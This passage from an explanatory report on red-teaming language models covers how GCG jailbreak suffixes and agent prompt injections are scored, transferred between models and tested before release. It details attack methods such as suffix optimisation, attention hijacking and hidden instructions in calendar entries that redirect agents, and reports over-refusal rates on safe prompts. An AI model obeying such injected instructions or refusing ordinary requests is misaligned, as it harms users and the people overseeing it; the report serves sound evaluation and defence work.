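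and about 85% of those successes would be false. The real figure would probably be better, since many replies to a failed GCG attack are plain refusals that are easy to recognise. But the calculation shows why a scorer's accuracy on one set of replies is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

### Judging the content

*HarmBench* (2024), a widely used set of attacks and harmful requests, includes a classifier built from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to imitate GPT-4's judgements. The classifier takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the reply, and outputs yes or no. Because it checks for actual harmful content, it should reject most replies that agree to the request and then drift off topic.

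StrongREJECT gives a graded score instead. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, ask a language model whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. With $r = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ for the two ratings, the score is

$$(1-r)\,\frac{(s-1)+(c-1)}{8}.$$

A reply with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625, which is above the usual success threshold of 0.5. Refusals and vague, unconvincing attempts to help score zero. Testers can run these instructions on any capable language model, or use a small classifier that Souly and colleagues trained to reproduce the scores.

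One study compared several scorers with people's ratings of 1,361 replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking for refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average, while the average bias of HarmBench and StrongREJECT was only about 0.01. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six scoring methods on the same underlying model. The two that agreed best with people, StrongREJECT and one other, both break the judgement into parts. Methods that asked for a single overall verdict did worse.

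Content scorers can still be wrong often. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four of them, including HarmBench's, on replies to GCG and four other kinds of attack. They were right only slightly more than half the time on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies. The title somewhat overstates the problem, because people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT's classifier had already flagged as harmful. This excluded nearly all plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

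But a success rate is calculated from flagged replies, so replies flagged by mistake inflate it. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but it also reports that people chose the most harmless rating most often.) The paper suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the scorer's precision. If a tool reports 40% and people confirm 70% of a sample of its successes, the corrected rate is 28%. This corrects for false successes but not for real ones that the scorer missed.

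The choice of scorer changes GCG's results by a large factor. Nguyen and colleagues ran 250-step searches on 50 AdvBench requests and collected one reply to each, so every scorer judged the same replies.

| Scorer | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 34% | 90% | 74% |
| Trained classifier | 4% | 36% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | 18% | 34% | 28% |

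With a phrase list as the scorer, GCG would appear to succeed on almost every request to Vicuna, while both of the other scorers gave it a success rate of about a third. According to the StrongREJECT instructions, Vicuna complied with 24% of the requests even without a suffix, so GCG added only 10 percentage points.

### The Resurgence study

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of judging whether an attack succeeded, a list of refusal phrases and GPT-4o. They attacked three models with requests from AdvBench and with GPT-4o-written requests for harmful computer code. They ran the attack on each request ten times with different seeds and averaged the results. Their "prefix" score, which comes from the phrase list, counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no listed refusal phrase, whether or not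 the reply matches the target string.

| Model | AdvBench, phrase list | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding, phrase list | Coding, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not used | 4.0% | not used | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, judging responses with GPT-4o instead of the phrase list reduced the measured success rate by about a third for Qwen and by more than 40% for Llama. The phrase list was useless for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning, because that reasoning rarely contains a standard refusal.

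Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to GCG, but their evidence is thin. They tested only one model of each size, and the three models came from different developers and were trained differently. Their searches were also short, and better-defended models tend to need longer ones. Each search ran for 200 steps with 100 candidates per step, or 20,000 evaluations, about 8% of the number in the original 2023 search. Li and colleagues, using a different search and scorer, succeeded on most requests to Qwen3.5-4B, a much larger model than either of the two small ones in Tan's study.

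They also conclude that coding requests are easier to attack at every model size. That holds for Llama and GPT-OSS. For Qwen, the difference was only 3.5 points when GPT-4o judged the attacks, about as large as the variation between runs, and the phrase list gave a slightly lower success rate for coding.

GPT-4o is a stricter judge than a phrase list, but still imperfect. The judging instructions printed in the paper include the reply but not the request, so GPT-4o couldn't check whether the reply answered the request. One coding reply that the paper presents as harmful connects to a placeholder address and logs in with the literal words "username" and "password", so it's doubtful that anyone could do harm with it.

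### Apparent jailbreaks with made-up content

A model can stop refusing without giving the attacker anything useful. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, describe four ways this happens: the model may argue against the request while seeming to answer it, drift to another subject, give wrong instructions, or produce incoherent text. They name GCG's garbled strings as one cause of the incoherent text.

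Mei and colleagues describe a prompt that contained instructions for an explosive and asked for one missing figure. The model replied that the instructions didn't give the figure, and both a phrase list and HarmBench's classifier counted this reply as a successful attack. Another model confidently gave a figure that contradicted an expert's reference answer. To catch errors like these, Mei and colleagues wrote reference answers for some requests and ran generated code in an isolated environment, but most red-teaming tools do neither.

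A jailbreak that gets past refusal training may also make the model less capable. Other researchers had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, they got mostly vague or incoherent text. In two further experiments, rewriting prompts with jailbreak methods made models noticeably worse at answering them.

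Whether a wrong recipe should count as a success depends on the purpose of the test. A developer testing whether refusal training held should probably count it, because a more capable model with the same weakness might get the recipe right. It should not count in an estimate of how much the model would help a criminal. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated a sincere attempt to comply as harmful even when the content was wrong, while Mei and colleagues treated such replies as false alarms. The same scorer would therefore have a different measured accuracy under each paper's standard.

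### Counting requests or attempts

A tester who sends several suffixes for each request can report the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Promptfoo estimates that each suffix has a 2% chance of success. At that rate, the chance that at least one suffix works is 33% with 20 suffixes and 98% with 200. Testers could therefore truthfully report 2%, 33% or 98% for the same attack on the same model.

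Real requests differ in difficulty, which weakens the effect. Suppose each suffix works 4% of the time on half the requests and never on the rest. The average success rate is still 2%, but a tester who tries 200 suffixes would break only about 50% of the requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a distribution that researchers can estimate.

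Counting a request as broken after one success makes sense when an attacker needs only one harmful answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter rule, which counts a request only if all $k$ attempts succeed. This rule better measures whether an attack is dependable. If a suffix works 90% of the time, at least one of five attempts will almost certainly succeed, but all five will succeed only 59% of the time.

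Tools differ in what they count as one result. In Microsoft's demonstration of a stored GCG suffix, PyRIT sent the prompt twice, got two refusals and reported one failed objective. garak counts each prompt, so AVID's results for the stored suffixes are out of 26 although the probe has only two requests.

Repeated attempts also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of refusals as successes, independently each time, then a model that refused all 200 attempts at each request would still have at least one false success on about 87% of requests.

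Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat without any attack. With one reply per request, all three of their scorers gave a success rate of 0%. With 100 replies per request, the phrase list gave 100%, the trained classifier 80% and the StrongREJECT instructions 50%. An informal review by hand found a rate of about 42%. Some of the increase was therefore real, since a model that refuses once may comply if someone keeps asking, but the phrase list also counted many requests as successes when the model had not complied.

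### What 26 failures can show

If every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of $p$, the probability of no successes in 26 independent random trials is $(1-p)^{26}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/26} \approx 0.11.$$

If the true success rate were higher than about 11%, 26 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so 11% is the 95% upper bound. To lower the bound to 1%, a tester would need 299 trials without a success.

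This bound does not apply to a model that passes garak's 26 stored prompts, because nobody drew those prompts at random from the attacks or requests that the model might face. The prompts are also not independent, because they combine 13 suffixes with two requests. A suffix that has no effect on the tested model will probably fail with both. Even with randomly sampled suffixes and requests, the scan would amount to 13 trials if the two results for each suffix always agreed, and the bound would be 21%. If only the request mattered, it would amount to two trials, and the bound would be 78%.

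Sending the same prompts more often doesn't tighten the bound. Treating the 78 replies in NVIDIA's default scan as separate trials would wrongly give a bound of 3.8%. The extra replies show more precisely how the model responds to these 26 prompts, but they don't test any new suffixes or requests.

A tester could justify the 11% bound by drawing 26 requests at random from a large collection and running a new GCG search on each, with its own random seed. The bound would then apply to that collection, search budget and scorer, but not to an adaptive attack.

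### When success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A team that only wants to find failures needs neither condition, because one confirmed harmful reply shows that a weakness exists.

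To check conceptual coherence, a tester has to specify what counts as a harmful reply, which population of requests the test represents, and what the attacker may do. For GCG, the rules for the attacker include its access to the weights, its search budget and its number of attempts. The tester also has to specify how to combine the results of those attempts into one verdict per request. Chouldechova and colleagues compare a mismatch in these specifications to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one.

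Their main example is an earlier paper that reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation keeps the request the same and samples eight replies under each of 49 generation settings, and a scorer picks the most harmful of the 392. The paper scored GCG on only one reply, using the suffix from its last step. If a request has even a 1% chance of success on each try, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 tries will succeed. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the suffixes that GCG produced along the way.

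This also means that attacks need to be compared with simply repeating the request. On 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, Chouldechova and colleagues had an 83% success rate without a jailbreak, by sampling 50 replies to each request at a high temperature. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model and requests, though with a somewhat different scorer.

An attack success rate can be an invalid measure because of the requests used in the test. Many of those 160 requests were not really harmful, and some asked how to use adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one was clearly against OpenAI's rules to answer. A model that answers such questions will have a high "attack success rate" without having done anything wrong.

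The scorer can also be more accurate for one model than for another. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the scorer records, and FPR the share of other replies that it wrongly records, the expected result with one reply per request is

$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

A scorer can be equally accurate on two models and still produce different attack success rates for them when the true rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on both models, and the scorer is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, it counts 76% of successful attacks as successes (its TPR) and 16% of failed attacks as successes (its FPR), so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%.

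This kind of error can reverse a comparison of GCG results. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) scored the replies of Llama-2 and Llama-3 to GCG attacks in several ways. People found almost no difference, with success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. HarmBench's classifier made Llama-3 look safer (4.4% and 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool made it look less safe (3.5% and 7.7%). HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 replies that people counted as successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that people didn't count. Nearly all of these were refusals, most of them to requests about bombs or weapons.

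A tester can correct for such errors by having people label a random sample of replies from each model, including replies that the scorer counted as failures. The sample gives an estimate of TPR and FPR for that model, and rearranging the formula gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

This correction recovers the true rate of 50% for both models in the example. It works when the tester scores one reply per request. If the tester keeps the best of many replies, people have to label the replies that the scorer selected, because the scorer's mistakes are more common among them.

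## Do suffixes made on one model reveal weaknesses in another?

Suffixes made on one model usually reveal weaknesses in another only if the two models are closely related or the second has weak refusal training. A tester without the second model's weights can learn about it from GCG only if suffixes transfer in this way. Suffixes carry over much better from one request to another on the same model. The more requests a suffix works on, the more damage it could do once somebody has found it.

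### From one request to another

Many suffixes work on requests they weren't optimized for. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes on Google's Gemma2-2B, each for a single AdvBench request. They added each suffix to 741 harmful requests, for nearly 900,000 prompts in total, and scored the replies with StrongREJECT's classifier. Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest succeeded on 20–60%. Their strength varied even though the search settings were the same every time, so a tester who makes only one suffix may get a weak one by chance.

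The average success rate also varies between models. In a smaller test with ten requests and three random seeds, the average suffix worked on 35% of requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11% to Gemma2-2B and 2% to Llama-3.1-8B.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then compared ten suffixes, each made for one request, with a single suffix optimised on all ten requests, using the same total computation for both approaches. In five of nine comparisons, at least one of the ten separate suffixes worked on more requests than the joint one. It therefore makes sense to try every suffix on every request after running separate searches. For 50 requests, that means 2,500 prompts, which take little computation compared with the searches.

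Tests of whether suffixes transfer to another model should include suffixes that failed on the request they were made for. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four models, and some that failed on their own request succeeded on other requests. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. Some requests were easier to jailbreak than others, whichever suffix followed them.

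### Why some suffixes work on many requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the effect to attention, which a language model uses to bring information from earlier tokens into later ones. When they stopped the last tokens of the chat template, just before the reply, from attending to the suffix, nearly all of 1,000 previously successful attacks failed. Blocking the suffix's other connections only occasionally made an attack fail.

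They also tried the reverse on 300 pairs of prompts, each pair containing one successful and one failed attack with the same request. When they copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

To measure how much the suffix contributes, let $y$ be the vector that an attention layer adds at the last template token, and $y_S$ the part of it that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

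$$D_S = \frac{y_S \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

The scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1, so when a suffix scores near 1, the request must score near 0. Ben-Tov and colleagues, who call this effect hijacking, found that GCG suffixes scored about one and a half times as high as other text in the same place, including handwritten jailbreaks.

Suffixes that hijacked more strongly tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the best layer. That accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, so the score can't reliably predict how many requests a particular suffix will work on. But hijacking does seem to be part of the cause. Changing the search to reward attention to the suffix raised the average suffix's success rate across requests from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B. Weakening the strongest 1% of the connections from the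 user's input to the template tokens cut the success rate of a set of GCG prompts from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three models, and lowered general ability by about two points at most. The searches that produced those prompts didn't account for the defence, so an attack designed to get around it might succeed more often.

This explanation doesn't cover every GCG attack. Eddoubi and colleagues found that in successful attacks on Llama-2 that put the string before the request, the model still attended more to the request than to the string in most layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues also did most of their analysis on one small model.

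Ball and colleagues used a different internal measure, the refusal direction. This is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, and other researchers had found that adding it makes a model refuse and subtracting it makes it comply. If $r$ is the refusal direction, $a$ the activation for the plain request and $a'$ the activation with the suffix added, the suffix's push is

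$$\Delta = a \cdot r - a' \cdot r.$$

On all four models, a larger push was associated with a higher chance of success on new requests. Rewarding the push during the search raised the success rate on Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, and a stronger reward made the attack worse than standard GCG. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since a suffix that drowns out the request should also drown out whatever in it makes the model refuse.

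### The early belief in broad transfer

Because the suffixes of Zou and colleagues worked on commercial chatbots in 2023, many people came to believe that a suffix made on almost any open model would work on most others. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this with 13 open models in a 2025 journal article, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They used the sets of source models that had worked best in 2023: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. For each set, they made three suffixes on 25 requests, searching for up to 24 hours per suffix.

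They scored the replies with Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and measured how much the suffix added:

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max(0,\ \text{ASR with suffix} - \text{ASR without suffix}).$$

The subtraction matters because some of the models answered many harmful requests anyway. Setting negative results to zero can only make the attack look better.

Six of the 13 models, from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families, had undergone preference training, in which a model learns from ratings or comparisons of replies. On all six, the average gain from the transferred suffixes was close to zero. Some suffixes worked on models without preference training, such as Koala-7B and MPT-7B, but inconsistently. Two other attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, also transferred unreliably.

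Meade and colleagues don't think the 2023 results were wrong. When they repeated part of the experiment with the original settings and phrase-list scorer, they got similar success rates on Guanaco, MPT and Vicuna, and no success on Llama-2-7B. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The early work had mostly tested transfer on open models that were easy to break, and readers generalised too far.

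The study is less informative about transfer between well-defended models, because the searches on those models often failed. Suffixes made on Llama-2-13B added an average of only four percentage points on that model, so it's unsurprising that they didn't work on Llama-2-7B. A strong Llama-2-13B suffix might still have transferred.

A model can refuse plain requests reliably and still be vulnerable to suffixes. Meade and colleagues trained a base version of Llama-2-7B on replies written by Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it learned to refuse almost as consistently as preference-trained models. But after 100 steps of GCG on each model, suffixes raised the attack success rate by at least 40 points on the imitation and did not raise it on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes made on models trained by imitation also worked on new requests, including ones about hate speech when the search had used none. Preference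 training doesn't always protect a model, however, as a 1.3-billion-parameter model that the researchers preference-trained themselves was as easy to break as its counterpart without that training.

### Some models are easier to reach than others

Eddoubi and colleagues also tested the suffixes made on each of their five models against the other four. They again tried both positions and counted an attack as successful if it worked in either. In the table, rows are the models the suffixes were made on and columns are the models they were tested on.

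| Made on | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 12% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 46% | 43% | 0% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 13% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 63% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 5% | 59% | 41% | 73% |
| Vicuna-7B | 12% | 1% | 44% | 0% | 97% |

No suffix from another model worked on Llama-2, although a search on Llama-2 itself succeeded on 41% of requests. A tester who tried only transferred suffixes would have thought Llama-2 was safe. Transferred suffixes almost never worked on Qwen2.5 either, although searching on it directly succeeded slightly more often than on Llama-2.

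The high rates for Vicuna may not reflect transfer. When placed after the request, as usual, suffixes from the other four models succeeded on only 15–25% of requests. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, which used a different scorer and sample, Vicuna complied with 24% of requests without any suffix. Most of the remaining success came from moving the string to the front, which helped by a similar amount whichever model the string came from. Perhaps any odd text in front of the request weakens Vicuna's refusals. Testing a random string in the same place would show whether it does.

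Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Llama-2 suffixes did better on Mistral and Vicuna than those models' suffixes did on Llama-2, and Ball and colleagues found the same asymmetry between Llama-3.2-1B and the less robust Qwen2.5-3B. We can't tell from these results whether a suffix that beats strong refusal training is a stronger attack in general or the receiving model is just easier to break.

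In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that jailbreaks transfer better when they are stronger on the source model and when the two models' internal representations are more similar. They also increased the similarity by training the source model on the other model's replies to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks made on it then transferred better. A tester limited to black-box access could use this method to build a better surrogate, since it needs only ordinary replies.

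### The 2026 study of attacks on agents

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested whether prompt injections against agents transfer to newer and much larger models. Agents are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a calendar entry, hoping the agent will follow it instead of the user. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's action, so a program can check whether the email was sent or the money moved. This avoids most of the problems with scoring harmful text.

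Hofer and colleagues used AgentDojo, a simulated environment with office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In each of the four areas, they combined five user tasks with four attacker goals, for 80 pairs in total. GCG optimised 15 tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it, for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step. This took 204,800 evaluations, not far below the number in the 2023 search. They optimised each single-task attack on one pair, and each universal attack, which used the same 30 tokens for many pairs, on 18 of those pairs.

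#### Transfer from Qwen3-4B

The researchers made the injections on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models without further optimisation. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Model | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
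| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

These rates come from 20 task pairs that the researchers chose because injections for them had already worked on Qwen3-4B. This makes sense for studying transfer, since an injection has to work on the source model first, but it makes the rates much higher than a tester should expect from an ordinary run. Over all 80 pairs, GCG succeeded on Qwen3-4B 23.0% of the time with single-task attacks and 24.1% with universal ones.

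On the chosen pairs, single-task attacks succeeded on Qwen3-32B 40% as often as on the source model, and universal attacks succeeded 76% as often. If the same proportions held for all 80 pairs, about 9% of single-task and 18% of universal attacks would work on Qwen3-32B. These estimates are rough because an injection that fails on the small model could still work on the larger one.

The attacks still worked on a Qwen model with nearly 60 times as many parameters as the source, but almost never worked outside the Qwen family, so family seems to matter more than size. Transfer between Llama-2 models failed, and the difference may come from the selection of working attacks, the different task or the models' training. Hofer and colleagues used only one source model and note that optimising on several might improve transfer to other families.

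The 7.7% for Gemini is harder to interpret. It amounts to about 37 successes in 480 runs (20 pairs, four searches and six trials of each result). But four searches can produce only four universal attacks, so one unusually good string could account for much of the difference from GPT-5.

#### How GCG compared with the other attacks

The study also ran TAP, in which a language model writes and refines the injections in plain English. TAP did much better than GCG over the full set of pairs, even though it had only black-box access.

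| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | under 1% (transferred) |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% (transferred) |
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

TAP could adjust to GPT-5's replies and GCG could not, so the GPT-5 column reflects differences in access as much as differences in method. Universal TAP's average success rate on GPT-5 was under 5%, but with repeated attempts it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs.

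The comparison on Qwen3-4B is fairer, but TAP had the advantage of using GPT-5, a strong model, to write the injections. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them, universal TAP's success rate fell to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's, though single-task TAP still reached 36.6%. A single-task run took about 0.6 hours with TAP, compared with 1.5 hours on an H200 GPU with GCG. A universal GCG run took nearly 22 hours.

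Both methods worked better than stating the attacker's instruction plainly or surrounding it with random characters. The plain instruction worked about 25% of the time on the messaging tasks and 20% on the banking tasks, but almost never on the others. Tests of GCG injections should therefore always include the plain instruction as a baseline. Otherwise, testers may credit the adversarial tokens with successes that the instruction would have had anyway.

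The gradient added little. When the researchers replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with randomly chosen tokens and kept everything else the same, the success rate on the messaging and office tasks was about 33%, compared with 25% for standard GCG. Random search still has to compute the loss for each candidate, so it can't be run directly on a service that returns only text.

### PyRIT's demonstration

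Microsoft's guide to PyRIT includes an example of a stored suffix. According to the guide, the suffix came from a search on Phi-3-mini, and the example sends that model a request for instructions for making an incendiary weapon, with and without the suffix. In the recorded run of 12 December 2025, the model refuses both times.

It isn't clear which model refused. The text explains how to connect to Phi-3-mini, but the code sets up a general-purpose connection without naming a model, so PyRIT would use whichever one the tester's settings specify. The output doesn't name the model either. If it was Phi-3-mini, the suffix failed on the model it was made for, perhaps because the weights, chat template or system prompt had changed. If it was another model, the suffix didn't transfer. One more line of output, giving the model's name and version, would have shown which of these happened.

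The demonstration shows that PyRIT can add a suffix, send the prompt and correctly record a refusal, but not that a GCG suffix changed any model's behaviour.

### nanoGCG-redteam: searching on one model and testing another

*nanoGCG-redteam*, a modified version of nanoGCG, automates tests of whether a suffix made on one model works on another. According to its page on PyPI, the main index of Python software, the tester loads a local model to supply the gradients and gives the address of an external service. The program runs the search on the local model, sends the optimised string to the service and returns the service's replies along with the usual strings and losses. The service can be a commercial model or a complete application with its own filters and system prompt. The program can't operate a chat website such as ChatGPT's, and the tester has to score the replies separately.

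As documented, the package doesn't use the service's replies to guide the search. The loss still measures only how likely the local model is to produce the target string, so the package makes transfer tests more convenient without making transfer more likely.

The example on PyPI uses GPT-2 as the local model and runs for 50 steps. It can check that the software works, but it would make a poor attack. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 that never had refusal training, so the search has no refusals to overcome. If the resulting string fails on a modern chatbot, the tester learns almost nothing about that chatbot.

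#### When the local model is a good substitute

Suffixes transfer most reliably when the product runs a known open model without changes. The tester can download the same weights, run GCG on them and use the service only to check the result. The search should use the product's system prompt and chat template if the tester knows them. If a suffix works locally but fails on the service, the cause is probably a filter, a different prompt or different numerical precision.

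A fine-tuned copy of a known model is also a reasonable target. Companies often train an open model further on their own data. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, made GCG prompts on several released models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The prompts consistently worked best on versions of the model they were made on. An attacker who knows which open model a company started with may therefore be able to prepare an attack before the product exists. If a suffix fails on a fine-tuned copy, that is weaker evidence of robustness than a failure on identical weights, because the extra training may have disrupted the suffix without making the model more robust.

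The evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer between models that are related only by family. Injections transferred between Qwen3 models, but suffixes didn't transfer between Llama-2 models. Microsoft tested Phi-4 with suffixes made on an earlier Phi model. Suffixes from an older version are still worth trying in this way, but they can't replace a search on the new model.

A shared tokenizer helps suffixes transfer because the tested model can receive the same token sequence that the search found. It also makes it easier to search on several models at once. Meade and colleagues couldn't combine Llama-2 with Gemma or Starling because their tokenizers differ from Llama-2's. But a shared tokenizer isn't enough. Vicuna and Llama-2 split text in the same way, yet none of the suffixes made on Vicuna worked on Llama-2 in the tests by Eddoubi and colleagues.

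A tester who has the tested model's weights can save time by starting the search from a suffix made on another model. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, first searched on one model for a suffix that produced just the first word of the target string, then continued the search on another model with the full target. Starting from a Mistral suffix raised the success rate on Llama-2 from 19.5% to 28.9% with the same total number of steps, even though the two models use different tokenizers. Starting from a Llama-2 suffix raised it to 39.0%, so much of the gain came from splitting the search into two stages. The continued search is a new white-box attack, and its success doesn't mean that the original suffix would have worked unchanged.

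#### Checks for a transfer test

A tester using nanoGCG-redteam, or any stored suffix, should run the finished string on the local model first and read the reply. If the attack doesn't work there, sending it to the service is mostly a waste of time. The tester should also send the service the plain request and the same request with a random string as long as the suffix, several times each. The suffix has transferred only if it gets harmful replies more often than both.

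Making several suffixes with different seeds also helps, as does trying some from the middle of each search along with the final ones. A test report should name both the model tested and the local model used to make the suffixes, because "GCG failed on our chatbot" could describe a search on the chatbot's own weights or a 50-step search on GPT-2.

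## How are these tools used before a model or product is released?

How a team can use GCG before a release depends mainly on whether it has the weights of the model it plans to ship. The model's developer has them, and so does a company that builds a product on a downloaded open-weight model. A company that pays to query someone else's model doesn't, so it can only test that model with suffixes optimized on another one.

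| Tester | Form of GCG it can run | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Live search on the model itself | On release candidates, and again on the final weights |
| Company building on an open-weight model | Live search on its own copy, then the finished strings through the whole product | Before launch, once the fine-tuning and system prompt are settled |
| Company that only queries a service | Stored suffixes, or suffixes made on a surrogate model | Before launch, and again whenever the provider changes the model |

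Every round of training changes a model's weights, so the result of a live search on an early version may not hold for the final one. But if the first search runs the day before release, the developer has no time to fix the problems it finds. A reasonable compromise is to run a short search on each release candidate (a version the developer might ship) and a full search on the last one. If the developer retrains that version, it must run a new search.

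A company that builds on an open-weight model can't rely on the original developer's tests, because its own fine-tuning may have changed how the model refuses harmful requests. The company also has to test the finished product, including its filters.

A company that can only query a provider's service may get different test results from month to month because the provider can update the model. The provider has the weights, so it may be the company's best source of evidence about gradient attacks. The company can ask whether the provider ran a live search and on which version of the model.

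### How Microsoft tested Phi-3

Microsoft's Phi models are small open-weight models, and the company has published accounts of how it tested them. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle, which Microsoft repeated several times for the three Phi-3 models of April 2024:

1. The safety team collected examples for safety training.
2. It trained the model on them, mixed with ordinary training examples.
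3. It ran safety benchmarks on the resulting versions and picked release candidates.
4. The AI Red Team, an independent group within Microsoft, attacked the candidates.
5. The failures determined what the next round of training should cover.

The AI Red Team imitated two kinds of user. The "low-skilled adversary" simply asks for harmful content, in one message or over several turns. The "intermediate adversary" uses well-known tricks, such as encoding the request in Base64, pasting in a public jailbreak, or getting the model to say "yes" to a series of prompts before asking for something harmful. PyRIT automated much of this testing, including scoring the replies and using GPT-4 to play the low-skilled adversary in the longer conversations. The testers checked the scores by hand and corrected some. They also ran the same tests on three open models from other companies for comparison.

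The AI Red Team based both kinds of user on the most common ways people might get harmful content out of a model. Neither computes gradients, so they don't represent someone who downloads the weights and runs a gradient-based search, which is a real gap when anyone can download the model.

Microsoft tested the models before and after several rounds of the cycle, using prompts from the AI Red Team, and found that harmful content fell by 75% on average. This is good evidence that the fixes worked on the kinds of attack that had led to them. The figure probably overstates how well the models would resist new attacks, because the safety team wrote some of its training data to address the specific risks that the AI Red Team reported.

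Safety training can also make a model refuse safe requests. Microsoft checked for this with XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts and 26.4% of the safe ones, while Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% of the unsafe prompts and 12.4% of the safe ones. Llama-3 did better than Phi-3-medium on both, refusing 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and 2.4% of the safe ones, so reducing one kind of error doesn't necessarily increase the other.

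A fix for GCG could cause the same problem. A model that learned to refuse any prompt containing gibberish would do very well in a suffix test, but it would also refuse people who paste in error logs or scraps of code. A team that retrains a model against suffixes should therefore test it on harmless prompts that contain odd text.

### The GCG test of Phi-4

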